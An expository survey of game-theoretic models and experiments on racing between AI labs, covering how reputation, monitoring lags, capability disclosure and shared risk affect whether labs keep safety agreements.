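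The economist Michihiro Kandori examined whether a community can cooperate with no shared record in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). Players meet at random, do not recognise one another and know only what has happened to them. They can still cooperate if anyone who meets a defector defects from then on, because the defection spreads until it reaches whoever started it. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, gives two reasons why this arrangement is fragile. Someone who sees the first defection may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread, so the threat is credible only if cooperating with a defector brings a large loss. A single mistake also eventually destroys all cooperation. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that occasional amnesties, in which everyone returns to cooperating, solve both problems.

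Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, doubts that even the repaired version would work in practice. If there is a small chance that a few players are irrational, he argues, communities need penalties aimed at individuals, which require extensive information and communication. Kandori's other result also relies on information about individuals. If each player carries a label, "such as reputation, membership, or licence", and the community updates it by a fixed rule, patient players can reach any mutually beneficial outcome. Labs already know one another by name, so they don't need contagion, which for them would mean a general race. They could more plausibly use a label, such as membership of a testing agreement that a lab would lose for a defined breach and regain after a set period of compliance.

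### Who could penalise a lab

Parties other than rival labs could also use a record of a lab's conduct. Each party in the table could penalize a lab that defects, but each would need different evidence.

| Party | What it could do | What it would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Rival labs | Stop sharing safety findings or end joint testing | Which lab defected, and whether another had provoked it |
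| Staff | Resign or turn down a job | Whether managers keep safety commitments when they conflict with a deadline |
| Customers | Buy from another lab | Differences in safety work behind products that look alike |
| Investors | Withhold money or demand better terms | Whether a breach makes lawsuits, bans or accidents more likely |
| Insurers | Raise premiums or refuse cover | How often incidents happen, what they cost and which practices prevent them |
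| Governments | Fine a lab, deny it contracts or refuse a licence | Breach of a defined duty, with evidence that would stand up in court |

Current staff probably see the most of what a lab does, especially with models it uses only internally, but confidentiality agreements may stop them from telling others. Job applicants and customers see far less.

A party that sees the evidence must also want to act on it. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, customers who expect low effort buy the standard product because it suits them better, and the firm suffers as a side effect. A business that buys an AI model will likewise go elsewhere if a lab's record suggests that the product will fail. It has much less reason to leave if the lab has neglected precautions against a danger that falls mainly on the public. Investors may even reward a breach. If a lab drops a promised safety standard and releases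 its next model three months early, shareholders may welcome the news even though it would worry an insurer.

Insurers and governments have better reasons to penalise the conduct that matters most for safety, though an insurer cares only about the losses it covers, and a government may want its own country's labs to win. Whether any of these audiences has penalised a lab for breaking a promise is a historical question. In theory, a record would help most if it reached parties who are harmed by a lab's misconduct and can act before the lab has gained too much from it.

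### Few rivals and cheap reputations

A shared record may seem unnecessary when there are only a handful of frontier labs, because they will deal with one another again and can retaliate directly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note in *Sustaining Cooperation* that the threat of exclusion or punishment strongly supports cooperation in small groups whose members can observe one another accurately.

The condition of accurate observation is hard to meet. A lab that secretly drops a safety test may not harm any rival obviously enough to prompt an investigation. Direct retaliation may also restart racing, which outside penalties could avoid. Suppose lab A defects while lab B keeps cooperating, and outsiders learn of the defection four quarters later and then penalize A permanently. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the usual payoffs, a penalty of about 2.5 a quarter would deter A. That is nearly as much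 as A earns each quarter under mutual cooperation, so outside penalties are more likely to supplement direct reciprocity than to replace it.

A more serious objection is that a lab could build a good reputation by publishing safety reports and keeping its promises while this required little sacrifice, and then defect when a decisive lead came within reach. The model of Kreps and colleagues supports this worry. In it, a selfish player copies a committed one until near the end, so good conduct before then is no evidence of commitment. If B starts out believing there is a 10% chance that A is committed, B's estimate may still be 10% after fifty rounds of perfect cooperation.

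Outsiders judging a lab's record do best to give weight only to conduct that a selfish lab would probably have avoided. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a lab is committed to safety. A committed lab would certainly publish a safety report, but 95% of selfish labs would too, so a report raises the estimate only to 10.5%. Ten reports, if each were an independent test, would raise it to 16%. Suppose instead that the lab delays a profitable release to finish its testing, which a committed lab would certainly do but only 20% of selfish labs would. This raises the estimate from 10% to 36%. A useful record would therefore note what the lab gave up in each act of restraint.

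A related problem is that the founders of a disgraced lab could start again under another name. Wolitzky's survey describes a remedy from the theory of online markets, where newcomers must "pay dues" by trading on worse terms than established members. A new lab might similarly have to share its safety findings for a year before it received any from other labs.

The record also needs to cover a long period. Wolitzky's lecture describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which the audience sees only a player's recent conduct. Whenever the visible record is clean, the player exploits the audience's trust, then slowly earns it back. Keeping a long record need not conflict with the case for short punishments, because a penalty can end after a year while the violation stays on the record.

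None of these measures would stop a lab that expected a decisive lead from its next model, because it would never need anyone's trust again. A record of past conduct could then help only by prompting others to act before the lab secured its lead.

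## Models of an AI race in which labs learn about each other

The repeated games in the previous sections mostly have the same payoffs every quarter. In an AI race, however, the danger grows as AI systems improve, and a lab that speeds up keeps its lead after its rival finds out. Several models include these features, but their results seem to conflict on whether learning about rivals makes labs more cautious. In two models by Fudenberg and Koh, labs usually find restraint easier when they learn quickly what a rival is doing. In two others, labs may take more risk once they know how capable their rivals are.

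### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two labs that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A lab's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the higher of the two labs' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed whatever the labs do. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold, but then it can happen at any moment, and it permanently ends both labs' profits. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

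A lab with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *A′*, earns profit at the rate e^(α*A* − β*A′*). The values below come from one of the paper's examples.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | How strongly a lab's own capability raises its profit | 2 |
| β | How strongly its rival's capability lowers its profit | 1 |
| *g* | Speed of the safety threshold | 0.5 |
| *r* | Rate at which labs discount future profit | 3 |
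| *h* | Hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives while the frontier is above the threshold | varies |

One unit of time is how long a lab at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. Each unit of a lab's own progress multiplies its profit by about 7.4, and each unit of its rival's progress divides that profit by about 2.7. The paper lets the hazard rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold, but a constant hazard is enough to show the main results.

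A lab that races instead of pacing raises its speed from 0.5 to 1. If both labs do so, each lab's profit grows faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 per unit of time. If only one does, its profit grows faster by 0.5 × 2 = 1. The labs weigh these gains against *h*, because a hazard of *h* reduces the value of future profit as much as lowering its growth rate by *h* would. Comparing the gains with *h* gives three regions.

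| Hazard in the example | General condition | Which of racing and pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | *h* < (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Between the two cutoffs | Both |
| Above 1 | *h* > (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

Below 0.5, the labs earn more if both race than if both slow down, so they have nothing to gain from an agreement to slow down. The public might still lose badly, because the labs in this model count only their own lost profit. Between 0.5 and 1, a lab gains by racing alone, but both labs earn less if both race than if both slow down, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Above 1, a lab no longer gains by racing alone, and the game is closer to a stag hunt. A lab with a lead would then slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing, because the safe period would be worth more to it than the part of its lead it gave up.

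In the middle region, whether slowing down is wise depends on what the rival does. In one of the paper's examples, the leading lab is at the safety threshold and the other is slightly behind. If the leader slows down and the follower does the same once it catches up, both are safe from then on. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short safe period. In that case, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. A difference of only 1.5% is enough to keep both labs racing.

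In these equilibria, each lab responds only to the two labs' current positions and the threshold, not to who did what earlier. Fudenberg and Koh also allow labs to use the whole history, including a grim trigger, and find that permanent pacing is possible under the same condition as before, that joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. A separate record of past actions would add nothing here because a visible lead already reveals that a lab has sped up, but this no longer holds once labs can hide their progress.

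Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because labs then gain less by racing instead. If the threshold rose at 0.75 instead of 0.5, both cutoffs would halve, to 0.25 and 0.5. But labs already well past the threshold may not pause to let safety catch up. Two tied labs above the threshold remain in danger during a pause, and with a hazard of 0.75, the paper's formulas imply that they would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.08 units of time. Otherwise they would race, even in the equilibrium that favours pacing. Labs that would have kept an agreement at the threshold may therefore not keep one made after they are well past it.

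### How much delay pacing can survive

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each lab deploys a model only after a fixed lag *L*, and that its rival learns of the model only at deployment. A lab can therefore race internally for *L* units of time before its rival notices. Both labs start out pacing, with their deployed models at the threshold, and a lab that detects that the other has stopped pacing races from then on.

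The cost of delay is easiest to see by comparing growth rates. Under joint pacing, each lab's profit grows at 0.5 with no danger. Discounted at 3, the stream is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4, taking the starting rate of profit as 1. If a lab secretly races, its profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 until its rival notices and at 2 − 1 = 1 afterwards, with the hazard present throughout. Its payoff is

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−(1.5 + *h*)*L*)) / (1.5 + *h*) + e^(−(1.5 + *h*)*L*) / (2 + *h*).

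The first term covers the period before detection and the second the race that follows. Both are measured from the moment when the hidden progress first reaches the market. Pacing survives if *B*(*L*) is no more than 0.4. The longest lag at which it survives, *L\**, solves

e^(−(1.5 + *h*)*L\**) = 0.8(2 + *h*)(1 − *h*).

| Hazard | Chance of disaster in one unit of racing | Longest tolerable lag, *L\** |
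|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 53% | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 63% or more | Any |

The model's unit of time should not be read literally as a year. If it were, the three middle lags would be about one, three and seven months, but a discount rate of 3 would make a dollar next year worth only five cents today. Halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises the tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.75 from 0.27 to 0.63, so more patient labs can tolerate slower information, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

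When the danger is greater, pacing can survive slower disclosure because a lab that cheats also endangers its own future, as in the repeated game. At a hazard of 0.5, this deterrent is so weak that pacing lasts only if the rival responds immediately. At a hazard of 1, the deterrent is enough on its own, and pacing would last even if the rival never found out about the cheating. Whether pacing can last depends on the speed of disclosure only at hazards between these values.

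Unlike in the simple repeated game, the defector also keeps the lead it gained during the lag, even once its rival stops cooperating. After racing unnoticed for 0.61 units of time, the defector is about 0.3 units of capability ahead, and its profit in the race that follows is about 36% higher than in a tied race.

Two qualifications make this less reassuring. First, each lab acts on its own estimate of the hazard, so the less worried lab roughly sets the limit on how slow disclosure can safely be. If one lab puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, the tolerable lag falls from 0.61 to 0.09. Second, quick disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure that labs choose it. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag and every level of danger, because a tied lab that slows down alone loses ground without making anything safer.

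Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator. Their analysis may understate this benefit because it assumes that hidden AI models are harmless until a lab deploys them. If a model used only internally could also cause a disaster, a longer lag would hide the danger as well as the broken agreement.

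### Stopping for good when news travels slowly

*Racing to Ruin* models a different decision, which is when to stop developing the technology. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both labs advance at full speed until they stop, and that a lab that has stopped can never restart. They also assume that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so the risk ends once both labs have stopped, and the labs keep earning profits from what they have built.

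If each lab sees immediately when the other stops, competition does limited damage. In every equilibrium, the frontier ends up somewhere between the point at which a monopolist would stop and a higher ceiling. The ceiling is the point at which a lab would stop even if it expected its rival to stand still while it went on. Once both labs reach it, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. In one of the paper's examples, two firms sell the same product and better technology lowers their costs. A monopolist would stop after 0.51 units of time, and the ceiling for the two firms is 0.59.

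This argument fails if news of a stop travels too slowly. Suppose a lab learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until the news arrives, the rival pulls ahead of the lab that stopped first, and the danger continues. If the news is slow enough, stopping first is worse than continuing to race, and there is an equilibrium in which neither lab ever stops and disaster is certain.

The paper illustrates this with a hazard of 1, a discount rate of 0.1, and values of 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β. The labs have reached a point where both would stop at once if each could trust the other to stop. With current profit set at 1, stopping together is worth 10 to each lab and racing forever is worth 1.18. A lab that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74. Stopping first is worthwhile as long as the average delay is less than 15 units of time. This limit is surprisingly long, since racing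 leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. With a delay of 15, news of the stop would arrive before a disaster only one time in sixteen. The labs can tolerate such a delay because stopping together is worth much more to them than racing.

When news is faster than this, both labs eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example, but each would rather stop second, because the second lab gains a small lead while it waits for news that the first has stopped. For short delays, this lead is worth about 7.5 times the average delay, but each lab loses about 7.5 for every unit of time that both hold out. Holding out for much longer than the average delay is therefore not worthwhile. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under some conditions on profits and risk, the expected dangerous progress beyond the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

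The result that greater danger helps labs cooperate also depends on the danger ending when development stops. In their conclusion, Fudenberg and Koh consider a risk that persists after both labs stop. A lab's restraint then depends on how fast the hazard is rising, divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. With a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard rising by 0.05 per unit of time, that ratio is 0.25 if the hazard is 0.1 and 0.05 if it is 0.9. A lab whose profit would grow by 10% per unit of time from racing would stop in the first case but continue in the second, because the higher hazard leaves it with less of a future to protect.

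### When faster news undermines a joint stop

So far each lab has known that its rival would stop if stopping were in the rival's interest. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops. They call this type "crazy", but a lab certain that it could control its models would behave the same way. Trust now means the probability that the rival is willing to stop.

There are two ways to stop early. Both labs can stop on an agreed date without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears. The possible outcomes fall into three zones:

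- With low trust, no lab ever stops, in any equilibrium.
- With medium trust, stopping together at once is an equilibrium, and so is racing forever. Neither lab would stop first.
- With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival is likely to hold out. Two willing labs may still race forever, but the probability of this has an upper limit that falls with the square of the odds that a rival is willing.

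When labs learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But breaking an agreement to stop together also becomes more attractive. A lab can keep racing past the agreed date and stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped, and it loses less by waiting if confirmation comes quickly.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to the same example, with an 8.3% chance that the rival is willing to stop. The first two columns of payoffs assume that a willing rival stops on the agreed date. The third assumes that it stops only after hearing the news. Racing forever is worth 1.18 throughout.

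| Average delay of news | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | Stopping together can work |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | Neither lab stops |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | Stopping first becomes worthwhile |

With a delay of 4, a lab that waits for confirmation that the other has stopped loses more than it gains, so both stop on the agreed date. With a delay of 1, each lab would rather wait, but if both wait, neither has a stop to confirm. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, so the shorter delay breaks the agreement. With a delay of 0.5, news travels fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile. The labs can cooperate again, but one stops first and the other follows, rather than both stopping on an agreed date.

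In this example, stopping together on an agreed date fails once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units of time, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56. Labs would therefore do worse with a moderate improvement in monitoring than with none or with a large one. By the same formulas, this happens only in a narrow range of trust, when labs put the chance that a rival is willing to stop at between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, as the delay falls, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together fails. The example shows that a plan to stop "once we have confirmed that the others have" can be self-defeating if every lab adopts it, but not that moderate transparency is generally harmful.

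### When knowing a rival's capability raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model that appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

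A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. *e*, called enmity in the paper, measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster. Each team makes its choice once.

When two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, a team that knows only its own capability does best by choosing a safety level of half its own capability. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, up to 1, so that a rival with no safety could at most draw level.

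| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 40% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 10% | 0% |

Revealing the teams' capabilities makes a close race more dangerous, because the leader learns that being more careful could lose it the race, but makes an uneven race safer, because the leader learns that it can be careful and still win. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when every team's capability is public. The risk is zero when teams don't know even their own capabilities.

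With less enmity, public information can be safer than private information. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the average risk is 78% with private information and 67% with public information. With two teams and the same enmity, public information becomes more dangerous once the maximum capability exceeds about 1.67. Knowledge of rivals' capabilities is therefore most harmful when teams care strongly about who wins and when skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues had already noticed that either kind of information could be more dangerous, although their paper is better known for warning that information is dangerous.

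*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and the one with the higher score is more likely to win, but not certain to. The decisiveness parameter, *m*, determines how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. If *m* is 6, a state wins 65% of the time when its score is 0.1 higher and 95% of the time when it is 0.5 higher.

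Public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is low. If a small lead barely improves the odds, a state that learns the race is close has little reason to sacrifice safety. When decisiveness is high, public information can be riskier, as in the earlier result. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, it becomes riskier at a decisiveness of 6. With the same enmity and maximum capability but no luck at all, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put both risks at 49%, which leaves no gap between them.

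Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures and researchers learn what works. This suggests that publishing capabilities would be safer early in a race than near its end. They illustrate the model with four historical cases. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that it was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate and credible information might have prevented that build-up. In 1957, by contrast, the Soviet satellite Sputnik publicly showed that the race was close, which led the United States to speed up its own programme. The cases show that both mechanisms are plausible, but they are weak evidence for the model because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and cannot measure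 decisiveness in any of them.

### Capability and conduct

The two pairs of models are compatible because they concern different questions. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. study information about labs' capabilities, which labs receive before making a single choice that rivals cannot respond to. Fudenberg and Koh study information about labs' conduct, which arrives in time for other labs to respond.

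An extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why the difference matters. When the teams have known capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader in the race chooses a safety level of 0.4, so it gets 0.4 on average and its rival gets half of that, 0.2. Both would gain from agreeing to full safety, because the leader would win for certain and get 1, and its rival would get 0.5. But if the weaker team could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.8, it would win and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the agreement would fail.

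If the leader can instead see the cut before the race is over and respond by cutting its own safety, the weaker team expects to end up with about 0.2 and does better to keep the agreement. Capabilities are the same and equally public in both cases, so the race becomes safe only because of the added information about conduct. The argument depends on the weaker team gaining something from a rival's safe success. At an enmity of 1 it gains nothing, so it has no reason to keep the agreement.

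Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information may play a different role when states can make agreements and respond to each other's behaviour over time.

In practice, information about a lab's conduct is hard to separate from information about its capability. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh have labs detect racing by observing capability, because a lab that is further ahead than it should be must have moved too fast. The labs in the model also know that they start level, so disclosure can't reveal to them that the race is close, as it could to real labs. If a real lab reports that its unreleased model has reached a certain level, the report may prove that the lab has kept to an agreed pace, but also show a rival that one more push would take the lead.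 Reporting that a training run has stopped, or how much safety testing a lab has done, can provide evidence of conduct while revealing less about capability.

Capability information is not always harmful, since it makes uneven or less decisive races safer. News about conduct can also undermine a joint stop, as in the example of waiting for confirmation. A better-supported conclusion is that disclosing capabilities is riskiest where labs have no agreement and no means of responding to one another. Where labs can respond, the benefit of having the same information may outweigh the harm.

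### More than two labs, open releases and leaks

All of these models except Armstrong and colleagues' have two players. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* would also hold for more labs if each saw every stop immediately, but they do not extend their results on slow news. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a related model of a race to artificial general intelligence, also asserts that its main result holds with more players but leaves the formal treatment to later work.

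Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, varies the number of labs. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and finishing earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan sets the model up so that three labs each spend 50% and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario and not estimated from data. With two labs, the share falls to 11% and the risk to 53%. With four, the share rises to 95%, the highest the model allows, and the risk to 81%. Adding a lab increases the share because each lab has one more rival to take the prize from and counts a smaller part of the total danger as its own.

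In the same model, if one of the three labs slows to the pace that is best for the three together, the other two slow only partway, from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. Because each lab makes a single fixed choice, no lab can reward or punish another. The model therefore shows how strong the temptation to race may be, but not how far monitoring could overcome it.

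Gan also considers the case where every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and any lab that did more research would raise the danger for itself as much as for the others. The labs would choose the same pace as under a joint rule, and the most dangerous phase of development would last 69 months instead of 18. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, labs instead reveal their capability levels, and a lab that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to hurry. Publishing the findings themselves removes that reason, because the lab that was behind catches up.

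Real open releases fall well short of this. Gan points out that they come late, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use whatever domestic labs publish. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run and modify it, raises a further problem for the models of Fudenberg and Koh. Even if both labs stopped, outsiders could carry on from the released model. The frontier would then keep moving, and neither lab could prevent that by responding to the other.

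None of the models includes employees, who might leak information. A leak would let a rival learn of hidden progress sooner, which should make pacing easier to sustain. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that news is always true, and leaks are often partial or wrong. False reports would cause false alarms like those in Green and Porter's cartel model. A leak may also reveal the research itself, which would narrow the leader's advantage.

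Similar labs may also need faster monitoring. In Gan's model of a pause between two governments, the follower needs 12 months to catch up in secret, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leading labs are more alike than the two governments in Gan's main example, so a detection lag that would be safe between unequal rivals could be too long for them.

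All of these models also assume that the players share an accurate picture of the risks and calculate the best response to it. Evolutionary models of AI races relax the second assumption by letting players copy whatever has worked for others. Real decision-makers may forgive a defection they should punish, or panic at news that should reassure them, and theory alone cannot show how often this would happen.

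## Experiments with people and with language models

Theory can show when restraint is in a player's interest. Researchers test whether players then show restraint by paying people to play the games and, more recently, by giving the same games to language models.

### Repetition works better with practice

In a laboratory, a computer can end a repeated game at random, and players know the chance of another round, which acts as the discount factor. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, most of which used this method. The data cover 2,415 people and 157,170 choices, under 32 combinations of payoffs and chances of continuing. Partners stayed together for a whole game and saw each other's moves without error. Each person played at least seven games under the same rules.

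Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how a player's chance of cooperating in the first round depends on the payoffs and the chance of another round. The table applies their estimates to the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Player's experience | 10% chance of another round | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 44% | 51% | 58% |
| Seventh game | 24% | 43% | 63% |
| Fifteenth game | 14% | 43% | 75% |

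Newcomers cooperate about half the time, largely regardless of the chance of another round, but by the fifteenth game that chance makes a large difference. The estimates for the fifteenth game come from only 1,030 people and fewer combinations of rules, but the pattern is already clear by the seventh game.

Early experiments found that the chance of another round had little effect on cooperation, partly because participants lacked practice. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play a single game under each set of rules against a programmed opponent. First-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36% as the chance of another round went from about 10% to about 90%. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó let people play several games and compared games with uncertain endings to games with known ones. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, cooperation in that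 experiment was four times as common with a 75% chance of another round as in one-shot games.

With the payoffs in the table, the grim trigger can sustain cooperation once the chance of another round reaches 50%. Even experienced players cooperate only 43% of the time at that threshold, and below it cooperation tends to die out. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as players gained experience. Their survey concludes that cooperation becomes common only where it is still a good choice for a player who seriously doubts the other. Payoffs matter for the same reason. If the lone defector's payoff falls from 5 to 4, the estimated cooperation rate in the fifteenth game rises from 43% to 50% with a 50% chance of another round, and from 75% to 81% with a 90% chance.

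The first row of the table may be the most relevant to AI labs. Labs deal with one another repeatedly, but they cannot finish a race to powerful AI, see how it ended and start again with new rivals. They may do better than newcomers in an experiment, because they can study the game in advance and their managers have experience of other rivalries. Still, the prospect of future dealings may influence them less than it influences practised players.

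### How people respond to mistakes

In the pooled experiments, every defection was deliberate. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) added accidental ones. In that study, 384 people at Harvard played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a seven in eight chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. In most sessions, the computer reversed one choice in eight. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own choice, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the one their partner had chosen, so they could not tell an accident from a deliberate defection.

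When cooperation could be an equilibrium despite the errors, people cooperated 49% to 61% of the time, compared with 32% when it could not. At the highest benefit, the researchers also ran sessions with fewer errors or none. Cooperation was 78% without errors and 82% when the computer reversed one choice in sixteen, but fell to 59% when it reversed one in eight.

People coped with errors mainly by being slow to retaliate. After a partner's first defection, they cooperated in 63% to 77% of the next rounds, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. The evidence that they forgave quickly is weaker. Once cooperation had broken down, they tried it again in 18% to 33% of the following rounds, compared with 6% to 28% without errors, so the ranges overlap.

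The most common cooperative strategies responded only after two or three defections. Few people used tit for tat or win-stay, lose-shift, although the latter was an equilibrium at the highest benefit and evolutionary models had favoured it. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one replication of the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and classes it as successful.

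This patience would protect labs against some false alarms, but it would let a defector go unpunished for a round or two, which could be harmful if a decisive lead is within reach. Both partners saw the same move, so the experiment does not test what happens when rivals have only private information about each other.

Generosity does not seem to explain the players' patience. After the main games, Fudenberg and colleagues had each person divide money with a stranger and answer questions about their motives. They concluded that social preferences were not a key factor in who cooperated when the payoffs strongly favoured cooperation. This makes the result more relevant to companies, which might tolerate an apparent breach for the same strategic reasons even if they don't care about their rival's welfare.

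### A race in which developers copy success

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built an evolutionary model of an AI race, in which developers copy others who have done well. The model later became the basis of an experiment. Simulated developers race in pairs for a large prize and earn smaller profits each round. A developer that plays Safe pays for safety work and advances one step. One that plays Unsafe pays nothing and, in the main example, advances 1.5 steps, but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings.

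The model has three strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and conditionally Safe, a form of tit for tat. In a short race, the prize matters far more than the profits from each round. The chance that a developer that always plays Unsafe suffers a setback is *p*. Payoffs are shares of the prize per unit of time, where one unit is the length of an all-Safe race.

Two Safe developers each expect half the prize, or 0.5. Two Unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast, so each gets 0.75(1 − *p*). Both would therefore be better off Safe if

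0.5 > 0.75(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/3.

But if only one is Unsafe, it wins the whole prize, worth 1.5(1 − *p*), and the Safe developer gets nothing. In a population split evenly between the two types, a Safe developer averages 0.25 and an Unsafe one averages 1.125(1 − *p*). Safe conduct tends to spread only if

0.25 > 1.125(1 − *p*), or *p* > 7/9.

When the risk is between about 33% and 78%, all developers would be better off acting safely, but they end up acting unsafely by copying one another. This range grows when more than two developers compete in each race, because it becomes more likely that at least one acts unsafely and wins.

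Copying a rival's last move does not help in a short race, because by the time a conditionally Safe developer responds, its Unsafe rival has a lead it will keep. Han and colleagues conclude in an earlier draft, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), that reciprocity is irrelevant in a short race. In a long race, the profits from each round matter more than the prize, so conditional strategies do well even when monitoring is weak.

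"Monitoring" here means only the chance that outsiders discover unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing from its product that round. Whatever that chance is, Conditionally Safe developers always know their rival's last move. The result therefore shows that reciprocity can work when the public is poorly informed, but does not show whether it can work when rivals are poorly informed about each other.

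Han and colleagues also find that in some long races with a low risk of setbacks, less monitoring would raise welfare. They measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs, so the finding does not cover harm to anyone else.

### People in a simulated AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned this model into an online experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Unsafe again brought 1.5 steps of progress instead of one, and it always earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which gives an average of nine rounds.

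Whoever had made the most progress at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Only a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The rules imply the following average payoffs, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round.

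| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

If players make the same choice in every round, Unsafe is better at a maximum risk of 10% whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the game looks like a stag hunt, because the best reply is to match the rival's choice. But players could change their choice between rounds, and a single Unsafe move was enough to break a tie. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the prize and face only a 10% chance of losing it. That strategy is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for sharing the prize.

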